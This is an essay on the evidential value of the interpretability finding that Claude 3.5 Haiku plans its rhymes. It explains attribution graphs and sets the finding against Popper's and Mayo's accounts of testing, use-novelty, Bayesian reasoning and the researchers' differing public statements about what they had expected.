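# The surprise of rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku: test or discovery?

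## Two ways a language model could write a rhyme, and the tool used to tell them apart

The AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. Five months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the company published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a long study of the model's internal workings that includes a case study on rhyme. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the model's most likely continuation at each step, and the second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

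The second line must rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. "Rabbit" does both. The model may have arrived at the word only at the end of the line, when it needed a rhyme, or before it wrote the line's first word, "His". The poem alone can't show which happened, because both processes could produce exactly the same words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study's field, try to answer such questions by examining the activity inside a model while it writes.

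### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters such as the line break. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To train the model, developers run it on a large body of existing text and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

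Given that description, the natural guess is that the model chooses its rhyme at the last minute. At the start of a line, its training target is the next token, so it could leave the end of the line to later steps. It could write a sensible clause about hunger and then, at the last word, choose one that both completes the clause and rhymes.

Training a model to predict the next word does not imply that it writes rhymes without looking ahead, though. Claude is a transformer, so the results computed at one token remain available at every later token. When training corrects the model's prediction of a rhyme word, it also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that fed into that prediction. Training can therefore preserve a computation at the line break that helps with the seventh word but not the next one. A line written without planning its ending may also reach a point where no rhyming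 word fits. "His hunger was like a starving" happens to leave room for an animal, and very few animals rhyme with "grab it". To rhyme reliably without looking ahead, a model would need a good deal of luck where rhymes are scarce, though much less after a line ending in "light", which has many rhymes.

Before the poem study, published evidence on whether language models plan ahead was mixed. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguished two ways information about later tokens might appear early. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because a later token will need it. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the next token is also useful for later ones. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

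Later work has not settled the question. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2, a Google model, because the components that looked most like products of pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. That experiment used general text and a span shorter than most lines of verse, so it is only weak evidence about rhyme. How far ahead a model looks may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models producing strings from a formal grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried relatively more about later tokens. A couplet resembles the path-finding task in one respect, since its ending constrains the words before it.

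### Improvisation and planning

The *improvisation* hypothesis is that the model writes a line without regard to its ending and picks a rhyming word only at the last position. The *planning* hypothesis is that the model represents candidate end words before the line begins and uses them to shape the line. A planned word is a candidate that the model represents before it writes the line that will end in that word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) draws much the same contrast, describing planning as committing to a candidate ending and then composing toward it.

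The definition of planning requires a model to *represent* the end word early and to *use* that representation. A model could do the first without the second, representing the word at the line break with no effect on anything that follows. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, gives each requirement its own criterion. A position in the text holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a researcher can decode the eventual rhyme word from the model's internal state there substantially better than from its state elsewhere. The position meets the stronger criterion, that of a "causally active planning site", if replacing the state there with the state from a run heading for a different rhyme shifts the output substantially toward that other rhyme.

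Even the stronger criterion concerns only the rhyme word. A model could choose "rabbit" at the line break, store it, write the middle of the line as it would have anyway, and retrieve the word at the end. To support a claim of planning in the full sense, a researcher also has to show that the planned word influences the words leading up to it.

A model could also use both methods. It might plan when rhymes are scarce and improvise when they are plentiful. Within a single line, it might have a candidate rhyme from the start but still choose a different word at the end if that word fits the sound and meaning better. Evidence of planning in one couplet therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of improvisation elsewhere.

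### From neurons to an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model with a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method has several stages, and people make choices at more than one of them.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. The layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process information within each position using neurons, which are simple numerical units. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

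The method therefore replaces neurons with features. A feature is a component of the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a concept people can name, such as "rabbit". Researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it is active and working out what those passages have in common. The labels are rough, and some features are hard to label.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that the researchers train to reproduce what the MLP layers of the original model put out. At layer $\ell$ it computes

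$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the information that the original model holds at that layer for a given token, $a^{\ell}$ is how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The matrices $W$ contain the learned weights, and the JumpReLU function sets any activity below a threshold to zero. The sum in the second formula makes the transcoder "cross-layer", meaning that a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both the squared difference between the estimate and the true output and activity spread over many features, so that only on the order of a hundred are active at a token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30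 million features in all.

The researchers replace the neurons with these features to get a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but only loosely approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the two match on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that this model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases.

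To study one particular prompt, the researchers make two repairs:

- They add error nodes, which hold whatever difference remains between the transcoder's reconstruction and the original model's activity.
- They copy the attention patterns, which fix how much each position draws on earlier ones, from the original model and hold them constant.

After these repairs, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still reach that output through different computations, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Both repairs also leave gaps in the explanation. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the attention patterns are copied from the original, the method can trace information from the line break to the last word of a poem but can't explain why the model moved it there.

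The repaired model yields the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Holding the attention patterns constant, along with one other nonlinear step, keeps the arithmetic simple: the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. A researcher can start from an output word and follow the largest contributions backwards.

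Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too many to take in. The researchers then group features by hand, putting together those that have related meanings and play similar roles, and draw a much smaller diagram of how the groups affect one another. According to Anthropic's account for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of some tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting diagrams as subjectively determined simplifications, and two careful people could indeed group the same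 features differently.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only a hypothesis about how the original works. The researchers test this hypothesis with interventions, in which they suppress or add features in the original model and measure how its writing changes. They finish labelling and grouping the features before they measure the effects. They also track how an intervention changes other features, but they give most weight to the written output, which is easy to interpret and less affected by artefacts of the method.

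### Reading a graph

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". As with the rhyme, two internal routes would give the same answer. The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

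In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals as output. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both feed a "say Austin" group. The researchers read this as two-step reasoning, and they report that a memorised shortcut operates alongside it.

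The effects of the interventions matched the main pathways in the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from an equivalent prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect that answer if the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, but would have no reason to expect it if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

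The same kind of graph can distinguish the two accounts. If the model improvises, a graph traced back from "rabbit" should contain one path that carries the sound of "grab it" and another that carries the meaning of the line, and the two should meet at the last position. If the model plans, features for candidate end words should already be active at the newline token between the two lines and should influence later positions. A graph traced from the last word covers only the choice of that word. Testing whether a planned word also shaped the middle of the line requires a graph traced from a middle word, or an intervention after which the model writes the whole line again.

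Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes and reported that it plans them. Since they expected the opposite result, they evidently did not just see what they hoped to see. But researchers can also abandon an expectation while exploring, before anyone has decided what would count against the new idea, so their surprise leaves open whether they tested the idea of planning.

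## When a surprising result counts as a test

In the 1840s the English philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about surprising predictions. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. Mill held that such successes impress the ignorant but should carry no special weight with scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts the debate since then. Philosophers now also disagree about what makes a result surprising.

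The rhyme result fits this debate awkwardly. Whewell and Mill were debating theories that predict something surprising and turn out to be right. The researchers at Anthropic expected improvisation, were wrong, and then concluded that the model plans. Whether they tested planning along the way depends on what a test is and whether the researchers' state of mind matters.

### Popper's risky predictions

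An observation gives no reason to believe a theory if the theory would have fitted whatever was observed. In 1919, Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but immediately explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls concluding that Adler's theory could explain anything. It could explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another dies trying to save the child. According to the theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove that they dare to do something, whether that is committing a crime or attempting a rescue.

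Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight. Stars close to the sun should therefore look slightly shifted in photographs taken during an eclipse, compared with photographs of the same stars at night. The astronomer Arthur Eddington reported such a shift in 1919. Photographs that clearly showed no shift would have refuted the theory, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift.

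Popper concluded from this that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction. A prediction is risky if, without the theory, we would have expected something incompatible with it. He added that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it.

The planning hypothesis was risky, since the researchers did not believe in planning and did not expect to find end words at the newline position. It was less clearly the target of an attempted refutation, because nobody can try to refute a hypothesis before thinking of it. If the researchers took planning seriously only after they saw the features, they were testing improvisation. By Popper's standard, they would have refuted improvisation and formed a new hypothesis that nobody had yet tried to refute.

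The eclipse also shows that a surprising result can fit more than one theory. Popper concedes in a footnote that classical physics predicts about half of Einstein's shift if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Either amount would have surprised someone who expected no shift, so astronomers had to measure the size of the shift to choose between the two theories.

### Mayo's severe tests

Popper wanted tests that a false theory would probably fail, but he had no way of showing that a particular test was of that kind. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to supply one from statistics. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, sets two conditions that data must meet to warrant a hypothesis $H$:

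- $H$ agrees with the data.
- If $H$ were false, it would very probably have done worse on the test.

A test that meets the second condition is a severe test. The condition requires a low value for

$$P(\text{the method produces so good a fit with } H;\ H \text{ is false})$$

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, uses the semicolon to show that this is not a conditional probability and that calculating it doesn't require a prior probability for $H$. The expression describes how the method would behave if $H$ were false. Severity also comes in degrees. According to Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the test would probably have found the hypothesis false if it were.

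Mayo calls the bottom of the scale "bad evidence, no test" and illustrates it with a medical scandal. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients joined Duke University trials of a model meant to match each patient to the right chemotherapy. A student had warned that the model's developers kept only the samples that fitted it best in cross-validation and dropped over half of the original samples. Without the samples that fitted poorly, the model was bound to look accurate. Researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data separate and found that the model predicted no better than chance.

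Severity is a property of the method and doesn't depend on how the researchers felt about the result. Mayo says outright that it is not enough to find a result subjectively surprising. On her account, what matters for the rhyme study is what would have happened if Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised. The researchers would still have built a graph, labelled the features and looked for an explanation. The finding is strong evidence if that procedure hardly ever produces apparent planned words in a model that improvises, and weak evidence if it often does, whether or not anyone was surprised.

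"$H$ is false" also has to cover every way in which $H$ could be false. The eclipse measurements came out closer to Einstein's figure than to Newton's, but they left many ways in which general relativity could be wrong untested, so Mayo credits them with severely testing just one piece of the theory. Critics reply that no large theory can pass a severe test by this standard. Newton's theory passed many tests that it would have passed almost as easily if Einstein's were true. Mayo's remedy is to break a large question into local ones that experiments can probe. This works better for some theories than for others. It is easy to do for the claim that a model plans, which is small and already has two parts. An experiment can severely test whether the model represents the end word early without testing whether the model uses it.

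### Data that nobody used to build the hypothesis

In Popper's early view, a fact could support a theory only if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. But astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions when Einstein explained it, and the explanation is still among the best evidence for his theory. The philosopher John Worrall asks why it should matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. He argues that the problem with creationist explanations of the fossil record is that creationists needed the fossils to write them.

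His colleague Elie Zahar had suggested in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. Later writers settled on a simpler version, which they call use-novelty, where data can test a hypothesis if nobody used them to build it, even if the data came first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Worrall's favourite illustration, the wave theory of light. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can find it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands on the far side. The theory, completed with that wavelength, then fits the bands, but only because the physicists chose the wavelength to make it fit. The bands therefore support the completed theory only for someone who has other reasons to think that light is a wave. If the completed theory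 also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports it even for someone without those other reasons.

The graph of the carrot poem may be related to planning roughly as the two-slit bands are to the wave theory. If the researchers learned from that graph which words to look for and where, they can't also use it as an independent check on what they learned. They could use a different poem, or an experiment on the same poem if nobody had used its result to form the idea.

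Many philosophers dislike use-novelty because it seems to make evidence depend on the theorist's biography. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, expectations and intentions have no obvious bearing on how well supported the theory is. In later work, Worrall answered this objection by asking whether the theorist *needed* the data to arrive at the theory, which depends only on the theory and the data.

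Mayo goes further and denies that use-novelty is either necessary or sufficient for a good test. She changed her mind after someone dented her Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and found one. When the police had its driver back into the Camaro, the fin fit the dent perfectly, and there were silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him. This double use was harmless because a car that hadn't hit hers was very unlikely to match so well. It is a problem when an investigator searches 20 unrelated factors for a correlation, because more than half the time at least one will look statistically significant by chance.

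In both searches the hypothesis was certain to fit the data because someone constructed it to fit. Mayo argues that even when a hypothesis is certain to fit whatever data turn up, it may not have fit if it were false. Researchers who fix a hypothesis in advance can still test it poorly, by interpreting the results generously or reporting only the favourable ones.

Mayo's standard is more useful here than a flat ban on reusing data, but it is harder to apply. By that standard, one graph could both suggest planning and support it, if the researchers' way of reading graphs would seldom find planning in a model that improvises. To know that, someone would have to use the same method on a model or a poem that involves no planning.

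### Exploration

Some good experiments explore a subject rather than test a theory. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically do them when they don't yet have a theory of a subject, or even the concepts to state one. Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent each independently introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in the 1990s. Elliott (2007) found the same kind of experimentation in nanotechnology, and Laura Franklin has defended exploratory work in biology that relies on instruments that can measure many things at once.

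Like Franklin's instruments, a transcoder of 30 million features records so much that nobody could list the possible findings in advance. With such tools, it is often sensible to look before guessing. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, make this case for large biological datasets, which are especially likely to contain things their collectors didn't anticipate.

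Exploration in this sense is a matter of degree. Explorers usually know a lot of theory, and one research programme can include both exploration and testing. The rhyme study falls in between. The researchers had two hypotheses and an opinion about which was right, so they were better equipped than Steinle's pioneers, who lacked the concepts. But they could have had that opinion without a fixed plan for checking it. Some scientists show that they had such a plan by filing a preregistration, a dated public record of their hypotheses and analysis from before they see the data.

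Philosophers are less sure what exploratory work can justify. Beauchemin and Staley ask whether and how detailed experimental practice of this kind helps to support scientific claims. Mayo gives a modest answer that fits this case. Exploratory work and confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, both involve inference, but researchers doing exploratory work may want to infer only that one model deserves further development, or that another is badly wrong.

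### Refuting improvisation and establishing planning

A single result can therefore bear quite differently on the claim that the model does not improvise and the claim that it plans. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher had a similar experience in their research on embryos. In earlier comparisons of species within one phylum, a major division of the animal kingdom, gene activity had been most alike in the middle of development. They expected the same when they compared ten species from ten phyla. Instead, gene activity was most alike early and late in development and differed most in the middle.

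That finding counted against their expectation at once, but explaining it took longer. Yanai and Lercher eventually concluded that the middle phase is what distinguishes one phylum from another, since it is conserved within a phylum and varies between them. They developed this idea to explain the contradictory patterns, so those patterns were a weak test of it, however decisive they were against the old expectation.

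Significance testing has the same gap. Rejecting the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect does not show why it has one. Ronald Fisher, who developed these tests, wanted further significant results from repeated or improved experiments before anyone credited a particular cause. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1978 that his field routinely skipped this step and treated the rejection of "no effect" as confirmation of whichever theory the experimenter favoured.

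The improvisation hypothesis is easier to refute because it denies that the model ever picks its rhyme word in advance. One sound demonstration that the model had picked "rabbit" at the newline position would refute it for that couplet, but it would not establish planning, because a model could merely store the word until the end of the line, which is neither improvising nor planning. Such a model would surprise someone who expected improvisation just as much as a model that plans.

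### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, separates what someone believed beforehand from what the evidence adds. For planning against improvisation, given a finding $E$, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(\text{planning}\mid E)}{P(\text{improvisation}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{improvisation})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{planning})}{P(E\mid\text{improvisation})}$$

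The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the finding is if the model plans than if it improvises.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a researcher gives planning a prior probability of 0.2 and improvisation 0.8, the prior odds of planning are 0.25. If the model plans, features for planned words appear in the graph with probability 0.5, because the tool can miss some planned words. If the model improvises, such features still appear with probability 0.05, through mislabelling or coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10. Finding the features therefore multiplies the odds to 2.5, which raises the researcher's probability of planning from 0.2 to 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

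Now suppose false alarms are more common, so that such features appear in an improvising model with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio drops to 2, and the odds of planning rise only to 0.5, a probability of 0.33. The researcher started from the same expectation and saw the same features, but should still think improvisation more likely.

The researchers expected the graph to show no such features, and they would have learned very little if it had shown none. At the 0.05 rate, a planning model produces a graph without them with probability 0.5, and an improvising model does so with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is about 0.53, so the probability of planning falls only from 0.2 to about 0.12.

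The effect of surprise becomes clear if we keep the likelihood ratio at 10 and vary the prior.

| Prior probability of planning | Probability, beforehand, of finding the features | Probability of planning after finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The person who starts at 0.02 is the most surprised of the three by the features and ends up the least convinced. All three saw equally strong evidence, as measured by the likelihood ratio, but their surprise differs because they started with different priors.

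The same arithmetic shows how a finding can make improvisation unlikely without establishing planning. If planning stays at 0.2, the other 0.8 could be split into 0.7 for improvisation and 0.1 for a model that stores the end word without using it to plan the line. Such a model would show the features with probability 0.5, the same as a planning model. After the finding, improvisation falls from 0.7 to 0.19, while planning rises to 0.54 and storage alone to 0.27. Planning is still only twice as probable as storage alone, as it was before, because the finding was equally likely under both.

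Mayo would object to part of this, because her severity condition concerns false alarms and doesn't use the prior. She holds that a claim can be probable but badly tested, and gives the Higgs boson as an example. Physicists thought the particle probable, if not necessary, well before they regarded its existence as well tested, around 2012. The top row of the table shows the reverse case. The idea of planning has passed a test that an improvising model would fail 95% of the time, yet the person with the prior of 0.02 still thinks it is probably wrong. A Bayesian finds that sensible, while Mayo would say that the low probability describes the person's opinion, not the quality of the test. Under either approach, judging the rhyme result requires finding out how often the method reports planned words when there are none.

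### Whether a contradicted expectation adds credibility

The main reason to think it does is confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as supporting what one already believes. Yanai and Lercher demonstrated it by asking 171 computer science students what relation they expected between wealth and happiness, then showing them all the same plot of made-up data and asking whether it suggested that wealth leads to happiness. Overall, richer people in the plot were less happy, but within each age group they were happier. Of the 119 students who had expected a positive relation, 42 answered yes, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had expected a negative one.

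People also demand more of evidence they dislike, and researchers tend to stop analysing once they see the pattern they wanted. A team that finds the opposite of what it expected has therefore probably looked for mistakes, which would mean a lower false-alarm rate in the invented example. A team hoping for planning might find it in an improvising model a quarter of the time, while a team expecting improvisation might do so only one time in twenty. The probability that the model plans would then be 0.33 given the first team's report of planning and 0.71 given the second's. So a team's expectation can affect the strength of its evidence by changing how carefully it checks.

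The best reply is that doubt also makes people miss things that are there. The students who expected a negative relation mostly rejected the reading that Yanai and Lercher consider correct. If scepticism halves the chance that researchers report planning, whether or not it is present, the likelihood ratio does not change. The experiment can't show whether doubt reduces false reports more than true ones, because every student saw the same plot. Expecting a result is also different from hoping for it, since a researcher may expect a model to do something dull and be delighted when it does something else.

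Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, defend surprise on other grounds. They argue that only unexpected results carry much information, so authors should say what their field expected and how the evidence differs. They criticise the habit of spotting a pattern, inventing a hypothesis to match and presenting the pattern as a prediction. Researchers who admit to a failed expectation have avoided this, and their readers can see which hypothesis came first. That is a good reason to value the admission, but the admission doesn't make rhyme planning more likely. If it shows that the hypothesis came after the data, it is a reason to ask for a new test.

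They also cite a study of crowds in which the right answer tended to be the one more people gave than the crowd had predicted. For example, most people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it is Harrisburg also know they are in the minority. The method works because well-informed people can predict that the right answer will surprise most others, so it doesn't support a finding that surprised the people who made it.

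The simplest argument on the other side is that an improbable claim needs stronger evidence, as the top row of the table shows. Evans and colleagues accept this, and describe a surprising finding that rests on one underpowered study as hype. But a second, independent experiment could provide the stronger evidence. If it also had a likelihood ratio of 10, the person who began at 0.02 would reach 0.67. The low prior may also have been a mistake. A reader who gave more weight to how transformers are trained, and to the earlier studies of looking ahead, could start from a higher prior and be less surprised.

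A less obvious argument draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then calls the hundredth. Another watches the 99 tosses, recites them and calls the hundredth. We trust the first person's call more, because 99 correct predictions are very unlikely to be luck and so suggest a reliable method. By the same reasoning, a wrong guess gives us some reason to doubt the researchers' understanding of the model, and therefore their interpretation of the graph. However, one wrong guess is weak evidence of incompetence. Marc Lange also pointed out that the difference between the two people almost vanishes if the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, because anyone can see the pattern. Planning is a similarly simple idea that other people could have come up with, so Maher's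 argument has less force here.

Selection is the more serious worry. Evans and colleagues report that the most surprising papers are roughly five times more likely than others to become massive hits. If researchers study many behaviours and write up the ones that astonish them, false alarms will make up a larger share of what they publish than of what they found. However, reviewers treat studies that contradict their own assumptions more harshly, so surprising findings may not be easier to publish. The best answer to the worry is a new experiment that the researchers would report whichever way it came out. Choosing a case for its striking result inflates the importance of that result, but it can't inflate the importance of the new one.

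The argument from confirmation bias holds only if the researchers had the expectation before they saw the result. If they work out what they had expected only afterward, the expectation can't have made them more careful while they were looking.

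## What the researchers said they had expected

The only public evidence of what the researchers expected is what they said afterwards in the paper, a post for general readers, an interview and a forum. These accounts differ on how firmly the researchers expected the model to improvise and whether this was an expectation or a goal.

### The accounts

Lindsey and colleagues state their expectation most plainly in the paper: "We initially hypothesized that we'd observe improvisation." In the circuit they had in mind, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would both promote "rabbit", and together they would select it. They don't say how confident they were or whether the whole team agreed.

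In its post for general readers, published the same day, 27 March 2025, Anthropic gave two versions of what the researchers had expected. In the passage about poetry, it called the expectation "our guess" and described much the same circuit, with parallel paths for sense and for rhyme. In an earlier paragraph about surprises, it made the stronger statement that the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

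Joshua Batson, the paper's last-named author, gave a different impression. He told the technology news site VentureBeat that before this research he "would have guessed the model is thinking ahead in various contexts", and he called the poem the most compelling evidence of this that the team had seen. Perrigo reported in *Time* (*How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*) that the researchers had expected the model to improvise, but his wording is so close to the company's post that the article hardly counts as separate evidence.

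The mildest version of the expectation comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, shared Anthropic's post there the day it came out. A reader quoted the sentence about setting out to show that the model didn't plan, and called the expectation shocking. Someone replied for the team: "It's not so much that we didn't think models plan ahead in general". According to the reply, the researchers had various hypotheses, including "unknown unknowns", and planning in poetry "wasn't obviously the best one until we saw the evidence".

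The writer of the reply uses "we" for the people behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic paper on features, so was evidently on the interpretability team. Jermyn is the most likely author because he had shared the post, but that doesn't prove he answered the comments. The reply appears in a copy of the page saved on 2 May 2025, so it was written in the five weeks after publication.

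### A guess, a goal or a list of possibilities

If improvisation was a working guess, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the graph was a test of that guess, because they had an idea of what an improvising circuit would look like and the graph could have looked different. It was less clearly a test of planning. The paper introduces improvisation and planning side by side, as two ways a model might write a rhyme, but the researchers wrote it after they knew the answer. When they guessed that the model improvises, they may not have worked out what planning would look like.

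The guess also left one possible result unclassified. If a graph showed both candidate rhymes at the newline position and paths for sense and rhyme meeting at the last word, the researchers would have had to decide, after seeing it, whether it counted for or against improvisation.

If the researchers had set out to show that the model doesn't plan, the result would look much more like a test of planning, because they would have had planning in mind from the start. They would have tried to refute the hypothesis that the model plans, as Popper asked of a genuine test, and failed. They would also have had a motive to look hard for mistakes in any graph that seemed to contain planned words, so the argument from confirmation bias is strongest if this was their aim.

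Even so, the goal of showing that the model improvised would not have been enough to make the study a severe test of planning. The researchers would also have needed to decide which features would count as planned words, and at which positions. Their method was also poorly suited to that goal, since demonstrating an absence of planning requires knowing how often the tool misses planned words that are there. "Set out to show" seems more likely to be a loose way of saying that the researchers expected a tidy example of improvisation and meant to write it up.

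If the team had several hypotheses and was ready for something nobody had thought of, it was exploring. "Wasn't obviously the best one" could describe a hypothesis that the researchers ranked a close second or one they had barely considered, so it doesn't tell us how surprised they were. Also, the more explanations researchers are willing to accept, the more likely one will seem to fit a graph by accident. Mayo's investigator who searches 20 unrelated factors for a correlation has the same problem. Planned words might still be very unlikely to turn up in a model that improvises. But if the team was exploring, the case for planning depends entirely on how unlikely that is, and the researchers' expectation adds almost nothing.

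### Whether the accounts conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears if the researchers believed that models look ahead in general but doubted that they do it for rhymes. Batson's remark and the LessWrong reply both fit this reading. So does a Hacker News comment by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. In the comment, which a LessWrong user copied into the discussion of Anthropic's post, Olah wrote that he and many other researchers had believed that predicting the next word really well requires doing a lot more.

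Olah gives the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" as an example of planning on a very small scale. To begin the answer with "An" rather than "A", Claude must have worked out that a word such as "astronomer" is coming. Someone could be sure that a model looks one word ahead and still doubt that it looks ahead to the end of a line.

The accounts could describe the same events. A team might list several possible mechanisms, take improvisation as its best guess and choose a couplet to illustrate it. There were 27 authors, so "we" may also refer to different people in different places.

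The paper and the post appeared on the same day, so fading memory is unlikely to explain the difference between them. They more likely differ because they were written for different readers. A post for the general public benefits from a reversal, and "set out to show" provides one. The writer of the LessWrong reply was answering somebody who found the expectation naive, and so had a reason to make it sound weaker. Lindsey and colleagues were writing for specialists and had less reason to adjust the story in either direction. Their version deserves the most weight. In that version, improvisation was a working guess, and how confidently they held it is unknown.

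Admitting that they had guessed wrong did the researchers little harm and may have helped them, since a finding that surprised its discoverers makes a better story. This weakens the admission as evidence, because people often trust an admission of error on the grounds that it harms the speaker. It is still believable, mainly because the accounts are broadly compatible and the guess was an ordinary one to make.

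All the accounts date from the day of publication or later, and none mentions a note, plan or message from before the researchers saw the graph, though Anthropic may well have one. Lindsey and colleagues think researchers in their field should often work without fixed hypotheses. Researchers who work that way have less reason to write predictions down, but an ordinary project message could still show whether they had a guess, a goal or a list.

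In *Anticipation in LLMs*, a LessWrong post from before the study, the writer thanks Jermyn, a member of the team, for comments and argues that language models may need to think ahead. People usually have a rough idea of what they want to express before they start typing, so a model that predicts their words well may need to anticipate where the text is going. Jermyn had evidently come across this argument before the study, but we can't tell from the acknowledgment whether it persuaded him or what he expected of rhymes.

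### Whether improvisation was a reasonable guess

By early 2025 there was good evidence that a model's internal state contains some information about words beyond the next one. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They took its internal state at a single token and tried to recover the tokens that the model would predict two or more positions later. Their methods included training a linear predictor and transplanting the state into an unrelated text to see what the model wrote next. At some layers they matched the model's later predictions with more than 48% accuracy.

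Pal and colleagues had evidence that a model represents later words, but not that it stores them for later use or uses them to choose the words in between, as the definition of planning requires. If a model is about to write "New", for example, its state will also make "York" easy to guess. *Anticipation in LLMs* similarly notes that a model could anticipate later text without any tendency to act on what it anticipates.

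Wu and colleagues, who distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs, designed their experiment to find out why such information is there. They trained some models "myopically", so that each position learned only from its own error in predicting the next token, not from errors at later positions. Nothing in this training rewards pre-caching. If a model trained this way predicts text about as well as an ordinary model, the ordinary model can't be gaining much from pre-caching.

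By this measure, ordinary training clearly produced pre-caching on an artificial task that rewarded early computation. On natural language, it produced more pre-caching in larger models than in small ones.

These two papers could have supported either guess about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The small models seemed to look ahead mostly as a by-product of predicting the next word, which suggested improvisation. But the trend with size favoured planning, since a commercial model released in late 2024 was presumably much larger than the ones Wu and colleagues trained. Their measure was also an average over ordinary text, which contains so few couplets that a model could plan every rhyme it wrote without changing the average much.

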